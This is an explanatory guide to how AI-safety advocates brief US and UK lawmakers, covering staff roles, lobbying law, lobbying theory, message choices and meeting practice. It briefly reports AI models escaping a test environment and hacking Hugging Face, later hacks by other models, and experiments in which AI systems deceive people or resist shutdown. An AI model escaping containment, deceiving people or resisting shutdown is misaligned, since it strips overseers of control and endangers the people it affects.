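# How advocates brief legislators on advanced AI: meetings, memos, draft laws and coalitions

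## How legislative offices work and what outsiders can offer them

Since 2023, a small number of advocates have raised concerns about advanced AI with the US Congress and the UK Parliament. They fear that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control, and they want laws that make developers take more care. They mostly meet staff rather than legislators, and these staff cover many subjects and have little time for each.

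The advocates rely on four tactics. A briefing is a short private meeting in which an outsider explains the issue to a legislator or staff member. It usually ends with an ask, which is a specific request, such as to sponsor a bill. A FAQ memo is a short document that answers the questions and objections an office is likely to raise. A model bill is a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or adapt. A coalition is a group of organisations or people who back the same request, so that an office hears it from more than one source.

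### Inside a US congressional office

A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as paid interns and part-timers, under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026). Many of these people manage the member's schedule, talk to the press, or help constituents who are having trouble with a federal agency, and do no legislative work.

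The Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's research arm, compiled descriptions of the jobs in congressional offices from 1,377 advertisements. The chief of staff is the member's most senior aide, who advises on priorities and manages the office. The legislative director leads the policy team and promotes the member's proposals in committee and on the floor. Legislative assistants do much of the detailed work. Each may cover from one to nine issues, and they draft bills and amendments, write memos and floor statements, and meet advocacy groups. Advertisements for the post typically asked for no more than two years' experience in Congress. The legislative correspondent, usually an entry-level employee, answers constituents' letters and also meets interest groups. The Congressional Research Service warns that practice varies between offices and that its sample may not be representative.

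Fellows are outside this staff hierarchy. The House does not employ them; another organisation typically pays them to work in an office for a fixed period. A fellow can have more influence than the title suggests if the member trusts them as the expert on a subject.

That last point comes from Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong. Akash, then working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few legislative directors. Staff also introduced him to two members of Congress.

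The rank of the staffer who meets a visitor is some indication of how seriously the office takes that visitor. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, wrote that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a legislative correspondent, because seeing them is easier than offending them. He considered repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers better evidence of standing, and claimed that CAIP had had plenty of them. He was appealing for donations at the time, so his claim about CAIP calls for more caution than his general observation.

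### Committees and their chairs

A legislative assistant in a personal office works for one member, on whatever that member and the voters at home care about. Committee staff work on the committee's subjects for its chair or for the senior member of the minority party. They organise hearings and negotiate the text on which the committee votes. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, shows that job titles in the two kinds of office are roughly parallel. A committee's staff director corresponds to a chief of staff, and a "professional staff member" may correspond to a legislative assistant. Committees also employ investigators, who have no equivalent in a personal office.

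Akash's account left out committees and their chairs, but he summarized how they work after a reader complained. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House or the presiding officer of the Senate sends it to a committee, in practice on the advice of the non-partisan parliamentarian. No committee is dedicated to AI, so an advocate has to guess where a bill will go, though Akash thought it possible to narrow the options to one to three committees in each chamber. The chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses which bills the committee discusses and for how long. Many bills die because nobody on the committee made them a priority. A bill sent to several committees is even less likely to pass, since any one of them can stall it.

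A bill can sometimes reach the floor without going through committee. Akash wrote otherwise, though he warned that his summary might contain mistakes. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, and party leaders in both chambers have ways to bring a bill up directly. Without that kind of support, a bill that the committee chair dislikes usually goes no further.

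### From idea to law

In the US, only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but anyone can suggest one. Outsiders therefore have the most room to contribute before introduction, when an office is looking for an idea and someone to work out the details. Once a bill exists, advocates can recruit co-sponsors and publish endorsements. In committee, they can propose witnesses and questions for a hearing, or wording for the markup, the session where members amend the bill and vote on it. Party leaders then decide whether it gets floor time. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

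Few bills survive all this. Advocates therefore look for a vehicle that will move anyway, above all a must-pass bill such as the annual defence authorisation, to which a member can attach an unrelated measure. (A president can also act without Congress by executive order, which a successor can revoke.)

UK legislative offices are far smaller than American ones, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI systems. She reports that a member of Parliament has three to five staff, many of whom do mainly constituency work. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some peers in the House of Lords have none. Hardly any office has someone who can spend significant time on AI.

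Most bills that become law in the UK come from the government, whose ministers and civil servants write them. Outsiders therefore get their first chance to influence a bill when a department holds a consultation, before Parliament sees any text. The House of Commons gives the bill a formal first reading and then debates its principle at second reading. A public bill committee, which the House appoints for that one bill, usually goes through it line by line and can take written evidence from the public. The whole House can then amend the bill at report stage, before holding a final debate at third reading. The Lords follow much the same steps, the two Houses settle their differences, and the monarch gives assent.

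British committee chairs have less control over bills than American chairs do, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally has a majority on the committee examining a bill. The permanent select committees hold inquiries into departments and policies, and their reports can put pressure on ministers, but they do not decide which bills advance. A backbencher who wins a place in the annual ballot can introduce a private member's bill, though most of these run out of time. Amendments in the Lords are often a better route, because any peer can table one and have it debated. Peers who have no staff also have good reason to welcome a competent draft.

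### What US law counts as lobbying

Advocates in Washington face two bodies of law that define lobbying differently. The first, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, covers registration. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbying contact as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about certain subjects, including legislation. Covered officials include the staff of members and committees, so a conversation with a legislative correspondent counts just as a meeting with a senator does. Merely requesting a meeting does not count. "Lobbying activities" is a broader category that also includes research and preparation intended, at the time of the work, for use in such contacts, so the hours spent writing a FAQ memo for a lobbying meeting count.

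A person counts as a lobbyist if a client pays them for the work, they make more than one lobbying contact, and they spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three months. An organisation with a lobbyist on its own staff must register within 45 days, unless its lobbying expenses stay at or below $16,000 a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income per client per quarter. The guidance gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and contacts her congressman in June and again in August. Her employer has to register only after the second contact.

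Those who register to lobby must first file a form for each client, naming any affiliated organisation that contributes more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. They must then file regular reports on their activity and political contributions.

The second body of law is the tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare group, pays no income tax on donations, but its donors cannot deduct them. It may lobby without a cap to further its purpose and may do some election work. Green-Lowe said CAIP's 501(c)(4) status let it advocate for particular laws and candidates, and it endorsed two candidates for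 Congress. The difference on laws is smaller than he suggested, since a charity may also advocate for a particular bill if it keeps its lobbying spending within limits.

For a charity that uses the tax code's detailed rules, lobbying has a narrower meaning. Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator or staff member that takes a view on specific legislation, including a proposal that nobody has yet introduced. Giving a legislator a model bill and urging its adoption therefore counts, but explaining how a language model works does not. A charity that reports its lobbying under these rules may also use the tax definitions for disclosure purposes. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) points out that fewer contacts with executive agencies then count, which can keep an employee below the 20 per cent threshold.

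By default the law tells charities only that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do. A charity can swap that vague test for a fixed scale by making an election under section 501(h). The scale allows 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its charitable purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of anything above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity whose whole $2 million budget counts:

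$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000 a year

No more than a quarter of this, $62,500, may go on grassroots lobbying, which here means urging the public to press legislators on a bill. Overspending brings a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and a charity that regularly overspends by a wide margin can lose its exemption. Registration rules apply separately. Spread evenly over the year, the full allowance is $62,500 a quarter, nearly four times the $16,000 quarterly threshold for registering, so a charity can stay inside its tax limit and still have to register.

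### Lobbying as legislative subsidy

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that lobbyists mainly give free help to legislators who already agree with them. Two older groups of theories instead treat lobbying as a way to change a legislator's position. Exchange theories hold that lobbyists trade something, typically campaign money, for votes, while persuasion theories hold that they change what legislators want to do by giving them information about voters' opinions or a policy's effects.

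Their model borrows from the economics of household budgets. A legislator has a limited stock of effort, made up of her own time, her staff's time and what they know. Her preferences determine how she divides it between one issue and everything else she cares about. The lobbyist adds to this stock, without changing her preferences, by providing policy analysis, political intelligence such as counts of likely votes, and labour.

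Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week for policy and gives four of them to AI. An advocate saves it four hours by writing a speech that the member had already decided to give. If its priorities stay the same, the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, so AI gets a tenth of it, or 24 minutes. An office that already gave AI half its time would put two of the four hours back into AI. Hall and Deardorff predicted that lobbyists would concentrate on their strongest allies, partly because those offices divert less of the saved time to other issues. More often, they thought, the help works like a matching grant. The advocate brings an idea for an amendment, and an assistant must drop something else to develop it. Each hour the office spends on AI now achieves more than before, so the office shifts more of its work to AI.

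The model explains some findings that had puzzled political scientists. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which is odd if their aim is to change minds. Campaign donors also favor legislators who already support them, and vote-buying looks implausibly cheap. In one analysis that Hall and Deardorff cite, farm groups swayed votes on the 1985 farm bill with only about $180 in extra contributions. Theories of lobbying as exchange also can't explain why offices welcome think tanks and public interest groups that have neither campaign money nor a mass membership. However, Hall and Deardorff were fitting a theory to existing research, and they left its new predictions for others to test. *What Happens After the Alarm* (Hall and Miler, 2008) later applied the same idea to legislators' dealings with government agencies, where intervening takes a lot of effort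 and brings little reward.

Advanced AI is an awkward case for all three theories because most offices have no settled view of it. Under exchange theory, undecided legislators are the cheapest to win over, which favours whoever has campaign money. If lobbying is persuasion, both sides should concentrate on undecided offices, where opinions are easier to change. The subsidy theory instead predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators, and that those they do lobby will not work any harder on the issue. Hall and Deardorff allowed an exception where a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to settle the matter and the result is in doubt. Those conditions rarely occur together, and a general briefing on AI risk with no vote expected does not meet them.

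The advocates' own reports give some support to both the persuasion and subsidy theories. García Martínez says that one in three of the lawmakers her team met agreed to back ControlAI's campaign publicly, which included acknowledging concern that AI could cause human extinction. That looks like persuasion, though ControlAI did the counting and some of those lawmakers may have been sympathetic already. Lending a name also takes far less effort than the sustained work that the subsidy theory is about. What Akash and hath recorded is closer to Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory. Many staff seemed genuinely worried about extinction but had no plan to act on it. About one office in ten was considering introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Akash judged that roughly four staff members cared a great deal and could help move a bill, and he guessed that finding them was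 most of the value of his trip.

Hall and Deardorff assume that lobbyists know which legislators are their allies. On a new subject nobody knows this, so advocates have to hold many meetings, most of them fruitless, to find legislators they can help. Well-funded opponents can search the same way, and can afford to give their allies more help once they find them.

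## Choosing whom to approach and what to ask for

Advocates make several choices before they request a meeting, and each affects the others. For example, a group that wants a new federal law needs a few powerful offices to do a lot of work. A group that wants signatures has to approach many more offices, but each has little to do.

### Congress, the states or the executive

CAIP concentrated on Congress. Green-Lowe argued that only Congress can both overrule very rich companies and make the result last. Congress rarely repeals its own laws, whereas Joe Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of president. Congress can also override state law (preemption), so a win at the state level may be temporary. Its members can pressure states informally too. Green-Lowe's example was SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill for large AI models. After the state legislature passed it, members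 of Congress from California pressured Governor Gavin Newsom, and he vetoed it.

Green-Lowe also thought states had too little money to stand up to AI companies. He noted that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with $20 million for the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice. This comparison is weak evidence about whether California could enforce a safety law, because lobbyists and government lawyers do different jobs.

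The main argument for approaching state legislators is that states have passed laws while Congress has not. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that Newsom had signed two more AI safety bills. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other creates a register of AI auditors, though not until 2029. An advocate who helps with one state's draft may also reach several legislatures, because Democratic state lawmakers share and adapt each other's bills in a private chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the states might move faster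 than Congress.

State laws can also push Congress to act. Companies that dislike having 50 sets of rules have a reason to want a single federal law, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put that choice to them in November. The risk is that the federal law will be weak, and it would be hard to undo because of the same durability that drew CAIP to Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would in its original form bar states from placing new obligations on developers in audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. Trahan later outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but she had not published the text by late November.

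The executive branch can act fastest, which Akash and hath gave as the reason most of the advocates who dealt with policymakers at all had favoured it. A new agency or licensing regime, however, usually needs Congress. On 12 June 2026 a Commerce Department export-control directive led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, without any new law. But the executive can also decline to act, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found President Trump still opposed to regulation that September.

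CAIP's argument shows where a win would matter most, but it is less useful for judging how likely each win is. So far, advocates have had more success in the states. A group with only a few staff might reasonably start there, provided it also watches for federal efforts to preempt state laws.

### A few offices or as many as possible

CAIP's staff met with the same congressional staffers for 30 minutes about once a quarter. Green-Lowe wrote that these staffers included most of those responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. At each meeting, CAIP could check that the staffer had understood the risks and offer introductions to technical experts, sympathetic companies and constituents.

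CAIP probably kept returning to several dozen offices and committees that it thought mattered most. It counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, or a little over 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members. Even if meetings became much more frequent over time, CAIP can hardly have met with most offices every quarter.

A reader who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 told Akash and hath that a fifth of the members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit. Those numbers are a guess, but an advocate who accepts whichever meetings come easily may end up mostly meeting offices that cannot move a bill. Repeat visits also help because staff forget. Akash thought that just hearing about the subject again could move it up busy staff members' list of priorities.

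ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and approached as many people as it could. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Legislators themselves attended 126 of them. Few of her roughly 150 meetings were follow-ups. More than a fifth of the introductory briefings went to members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster.

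ControlAI first wanted lawmakers to know about the risk and to know that their colleagues take it seriously, which García Martínez calls common knowledge. The first supporters took the biggest chance because nobody they trusted had already joined. García Martínez describes steady growth until the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, then faster growth as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. If she is right, broad support helps only above a certain number, and a group that stops at 20 supporters gains little. She also gives some credit to advances in AI and a scandal over sexualised deepfakes in the same period, and nobody can say how much of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

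It makes sense to focus on a few offices when a few chairs and their staff decide which bills advance, and to contact many when each member can meet the request alone. An advocate can also do one after the other. Akash first sent a mass email to technology staff, then followed up personally with the few who had shown real interest. That order suits an advocate who is still looking for allies.

### What to ask for, and what it costs

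The easiest thing to ask a legislator for is a signature. ControlAI's statement is four sentences long and does not commit signatories to a particular law. Its wording also makes it easier to sign. It opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so a lawmaker can sign without claiming any expertise. It ends by calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which it says the UK has already promised. Signatories risk ridicule, but that risk falls as more people sign.

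Backing an existing bill is harder for an office, because someone has to read it and the member then has to defend provisions that party leaders or local employers may dislike. But another office has already found a sponsor and drafted the bill. Green-Lowe found that most offices want to support a bill only if they think it has a good chance of passing, so it also gets easier to win their support as others join.

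CAIP endorsed about a dozen moderate bills, including proposals to fund voluntary AI standards and to give academics computing power for research. Green-Lowe thought CAIP should not spend much more time on them, because they already had broad support, other groups were promoting them, and Congress would probably pass them once it turned to AI. That is a fair argument about popular bills, but CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on developing checks on people who buy synthetic DNA. When no other group has endorsed a bill, a legislator's office may take a single endorsement as a sign that somebody cares about it.

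A new law is the most demanding request. The sponsor has to find staff time and co-sponsors, win over a committee, and use up goodwill that could have gone to something else. The difficulty also depends on how far the law goes. Green-Lowe wrote that raising a ban or pause on research into superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) tended to produce "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting. Proposing mandatory security audits led to invitations to come back and meet more senior staff.

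ControlAI later asked for a prohibition, but only after the statement had made lawmakers familiar with the issue. That order may explain much of the difference, and so may the country and the year. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, according to LaCasse. Two months later, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed such bans among the ideas gaining support in both parties. Green-Lowe's advice was probably sound for 2024, but advocates should check whether it still holds.

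The legislator has to be able to do what the advocate asks. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do, since they could "go home very aware" and be no closer to acting. She now raises next steps earlier in the conversation. She also advises advocates to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential and which they would trade away. A campaigner for carbon pricing, for instance, might prefer a tax to tradable permits but accept either.

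### Whether to say "extinction"

In 2023 Akash usually mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI systems making themselves more capable) as part of a longer list of threats, and he later wished he had stressed them more. He had expected staff to find extinction far-fetched, but their open-mindedness surprised him. He also thought that Washington's AI safety community discouraged people from speaking directly, though he accepted that some of them would lose "seriousness points" if they did.

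ControlAI used the word "extinction" in the first sentence of its statement. Staff and MPs who saw the text early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign it, but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had. It is unclear how the word affected support, because ControlAI did not offer a milder text to a similar group of lawmakers. A milder text might have attracted twice as many names, or the same names with less conviction. The number of signatories also doesn't show how many people read the statement and decided to avoid ControlAI in future.

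García Martínez concludes more generally that an advocate should demand far more evidence before changing a core message than before changing a minor one. She had good reason to distrust a handful of early reactions, but an advocate who follows her rule will also be slow to drop a core message that really is failing.

Some evidence supports advocates who fear for their credibility. Green-Lowe says that two reports from Congress used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in footnotes that dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. In 2024 Obernolte, who then chaired the House task force on AI, said his colleagues had become more realistic and did not expect "an army of evil robots" to take over. Advocates may never learn that they have lost credibility because, as Akash pointed out, staff are too polite to tell visitors they have made fools of themselves.

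A softer message can lead to a narrower law. Green-Lowe complained that a 2024 Senate bill from Mitt Romney and others dealt with people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction, but not with AI systems whose goals conflict with human values. If an advocate wins over an office by talking only about bioweapons, that office has little reason to address other risks. García Martínez adds that lawmakers will notice if a campaign changes its message to suit each party, and will stop trusting it.

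Much of this argument comes from confusing the danger with the remedy. Staff gave CAIP blank stares when it brought up a ban, but they were happy to discuss audits even though CAIP kept describing catastrophic risks. An advocate can therefore speak plainly about extinction and still ask for something modest. That seems the better starting point, at least with an office that has no settled view.

A signature, however, is weak evidence that a legislator will legislate. Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, and a year later said he would need a specific harm before making a law. Some of ControlAI's supporters have also called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, but García Martínez does not say how many did so, or how they compare with lawmakers who never signed. Stronger evidence would be signatories later doing something that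 took staff time or annoyed their party leaders, such as tabling an amendment.

### Lieu's Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

Lieu took three years to go from worrying about AI to introducing a bill with penalties. In 2023 he said advanced AI had "freaked" him out and called for regulation. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force and had grown more cautious. He said being scared of frontier models was not enough, because he needed to know what threat or harm a law would stop. In April 2026 he and Obernolte introduced a package of more than 20 proposals. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists better standards and evaluation, research infrastructure, government use of AI, and help for workers and small businesses.

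The AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is much tougher. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers including an AI system evading shutdown, at least 10 deaths, and $100 million in economic damage. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

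The obvious explanation for the change is the breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into the platform. Lieu and Moran announced their bill two days later. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the breach as evidence that the danger is "no longer theoretical".

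The breach may have hurried the bill along, but it almost certainly did not prompt it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face did not disclose the intrusion until 16 July, and OpenAI had not yet identified its models' involvement.

Anthropic's models going offline in June is a more likely cause. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that officials had to improvise with a trade rule whose only options were inaction and a complete shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. Moran was already working on a related problem, and in late June had introduced a bill that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). So by mid-July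 Lieu had a specific problem to solve, as he had wanted in 2024, and a Republican to work with. Lieu wrote his article to promote the bill, so it is imperfect evidence of his original motives.

The text of the bill also suggests that it was written with something other than the Hugging Face breach in mind. It covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill would cover the incident its sponsors cite. A bill drafted before an incident still needs to be checked against what happened.

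Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one event. The draft's date is evidence against that charge, but not against the magazine's other objections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that officials could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also warned that companies might do only what the law required instead of competing to be safer.

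Other legislators had proposals ready too, and the breach mostly drew attention to ideas that were already in circulation. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had suggested mandatory testing by the National Security Agency, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Reuters also described a new bill from six House members that would require independent security audits. The description fits the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

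This supports part of Green-Lowe's case for preparing early. He believed that when Congress was alarmed about AI in spring 2023, advocates wasted the opportunity because they had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. CAIP wanted its proposals to be familiar by the time a "warning shot", a disaster that changed minds in Congress, created another opportunity. Its model bill included emergency powers over AI systems that were escaping human control, similar to those in Lieu's bill. There is no public evidence that Lieu's office drew on it. ControlAI and several other groups had endorsements ready the day Lieu announced his bill, so they evidently knew about it in advance, but that does not show that they shaped it.

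Despite this preparation, no federal law had passed by late November. In August Lieu said that further hacks, this time by Anthropic's and Meta's models, made the Kill Switch Act more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But in mid-September Everett and Gold judged that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls, though Trump could still veto the bill.

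Advocates who prepare for an incident also need enough money to keep operating until one happens. More than a year before the Hugging Face breach, Green-Lowe warned donors that CAIP would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money.

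## Arranging and running a one-to-one briefing

Akash had done little policy work before he went to Washington. Like ControlAI, he got most of his meetings by emailing strangers, and the two followed similar procedures.

### Getting the meeting

According to Akash and hath, Akash's short email to technology staff named his employer, described it in a bullet point or two, and mentioned that he was working on a response to a federal consultation about holding AI developers accountable. The consultation probably helped, because it gave staff something to discuss besides a request for support. Akash was impressed by how many replied, but he gave much of the credit to timing. Offices badly wanted to learn about AI in mid-2023, and he doubted that he could have got as many meetings on any other subject.

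García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians who already took an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she also wrote to others, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone doesn't reply, she assumes that their inbox is full and writes again. She reports that nobody ever got angry about this and that some people thanked her. Anyone she annoyed may have deleted her emails without replying, but if an office is already ignoring an advocate, she has little to lose by sending one more polite message.

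Before a meeting, García Martínez looks up the parliamentarian's role, current campaigns and past remarks on AI in Hansard, the official record of debates, which anyone can search by keyword. In the US, an advocate would check the member's committees and the bills they have sponsored. She expected party to matter a great deal, but found that personal background was a better guide to how a meeting would go, such as whether someone had studied computer science, had worked on environmental problems that also depend on cooperation, or had a child working in technology. She also learns names and faces, and has got meetings just by greeting people by name in the lobby.

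The advocate needs to rehearse too. Akash practised on policymakers he already knew, asked them to be blunt, and started with lower-stakes meetings. García Martínez tries out new arguments on parliamentary staff, who ask more questions than their bosses and more readily admit when they haven't understood. A meeting with a junior staffer can therefore be useful even if the office never acts on it.

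### Thirty minutes in the room

ControlAI's introductory briefings lasted 45 minutes, and CAIP's regular meetings lasted 30. The example timetable below fits the methods of Akash and García Martínez into 30 minutes. Nobody has tested these timings against others.

| Minutes | What the advocate does |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Greets everyone by name, says who they work for, and asks what the office is doing or wondering about on AI |
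| 3–4 | Says briefly what they will ask for at the end |
| 4–8 | Shows which experts have warned about the risk |
| 8–15 | Explains why developers cannot fully control their systems, with one example |
| 15–22 | Answers questions |
| 22–26 | Makes the ask and waits for an answer |
| 26–28 | Asks which colleagues might be interested |
| 28–30 | Hands over a leave-behind, a short document for the office to keep, and agrees what happens next |

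Three minutes of conversation at the start can be worth the time, even in a short meeting. When an MP who was already late offered to fetch coffee, García Martínez's colleague accepted. She watched the MP join a long queue and wished they had refused. Her colleague told her afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to want to make a sale and leave. Akash opened his meetings by asking staffers whether they had questions or would rather hear about his work. Most told him to go ahead, but the few who had questions could save him from explaining the wrong thing.

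García Martínez introduces the risk that AI could cause human extinction by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. She advises against simply asserting the risk, because the listener will ask how it could happen and a policy adviser has no particular authority on the subject. She points out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of the leading AI companies on the list, then lets the lawmaker read. She says the names surprised her too and made her wonder what was worrying the signatories, and then she explains the risk.

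The list gets a lawmaker's attention but can't do much more. Companies that oppose regulation can also produce distinguished experts, and a lawmaker who has only names has no way to choose between them. Some lawmakers also suspect that the company heads are exaggerating to attract investors, an objection that a FAQ memo should answer. The seven minutes of explanation matter more than the list if the office will later defend its position.

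That explanation has to assume very little knowledge of AI. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Akash's contacts asked him what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. People at this level may stop following if a term such as "frontier system" goes unexplained.

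ControlAI likes to describe modern AI as "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, learns from large amounts of data, and inspecting it reveals little about how it works. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do it. García Martínez supports this point with 2024 experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, because a video covers the main results in under two minutes. She advises keeping examples current, and since July 2026 the Hugging Face breach has been an obvious alternative.

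She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must all meet safety standards before the public uses them. Lawmakers usually follow the comparison, but they may then want to discuss bridges instead of AI. In a half-hour meeting, that can leave no time for the ask, so it is safer to keep the comparison to one sentence.

Everything in the explanation should be simple enough for lawmakers to repeat, because constituents and colleagues will ask them why they got involved. García Martínez found that dense arguments can persuade people in the room and then be forgotten. She keeps about 80 per cent of her pitch the same in each meeting and experiments with the rest.

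Staff asked Akash about extinction, but also about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. An advocate who doesn't know the answer should say so and promise to find out, which also gives them a reason to write again. Some objections rest on an unstated assumption, and García Martínez asks questions until it becomes clear. One parliamentarian thought the risks would never materialise because a company's board would stop any dangerous project. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, since few people believe they do.

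By the time the advocate makes a request, the lawmaker will probably be wondering what voters think. García Martínez cites a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 79 per cent of respondents supported creating a UK AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A campaign group's poll deserves some suspicion, since people will agree to most things that sound like safety when their answer commits them to nothing. Press cuttings may work as well, and parliamentarians usually ask to keep the ones García Martínez shows them.

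Two staff members attended most ControlAI meetings. This lets one concentrate on the argument while the other gets to know people and takes notes. García Martínez once wrote so frantically that she made a parliamentarian uneasy, and she now jots down only key words.

### Following up, and telling interest from good manners

Akash sent his finished consultation response to everyone he had met, and he also wrote personally to the most interested staff. Only a minority kept in touch.

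Praise is a poor guide to which offices will belong to that minority, because staff are polite to almost every visitor. What an office does afterwards is better evidence, particularly if it involves some cost or risk:

- A staffer who introduces the advocate to a colleague is lending out some of their own credibility.
- An office that shares an unpublished draft is trusting the advocate with it, and giving them a chance to change it.
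- A legislator who makes a public statement, or sponsors an event in Parliament, has to answer for it if someone objects.

Even an introduction may just be a polite way to pass a visitor on to someone more junior, and a legislator may make one statement and never return to the subject. García Martínez watches for when a parliamentarian writes something down, but that mainly helps show which points interest people and is little evidence of whether they will help. After each meeting, advocates can record what the office agreed to do, then check a month later whether it did.

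### Akash's meetings in Washington

Akash's 50 to 70 meetings produced few of these stronger signs. One office in ten was considering legislation, which is five to seven offices if he met each only once. He found about four useful allies, three Democrats and one Republican, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. That was too few for him to say what sort of office was likely to have one.

These contacts outlasted the trip. Akash introduced several allied staff to Thomas Larsen, who was then setting up CAIP, so CAIP did not have to find them itself. Akash was judging his own work, and Larsen was his friend, but four allies from about 60 meetings is a modest claim.

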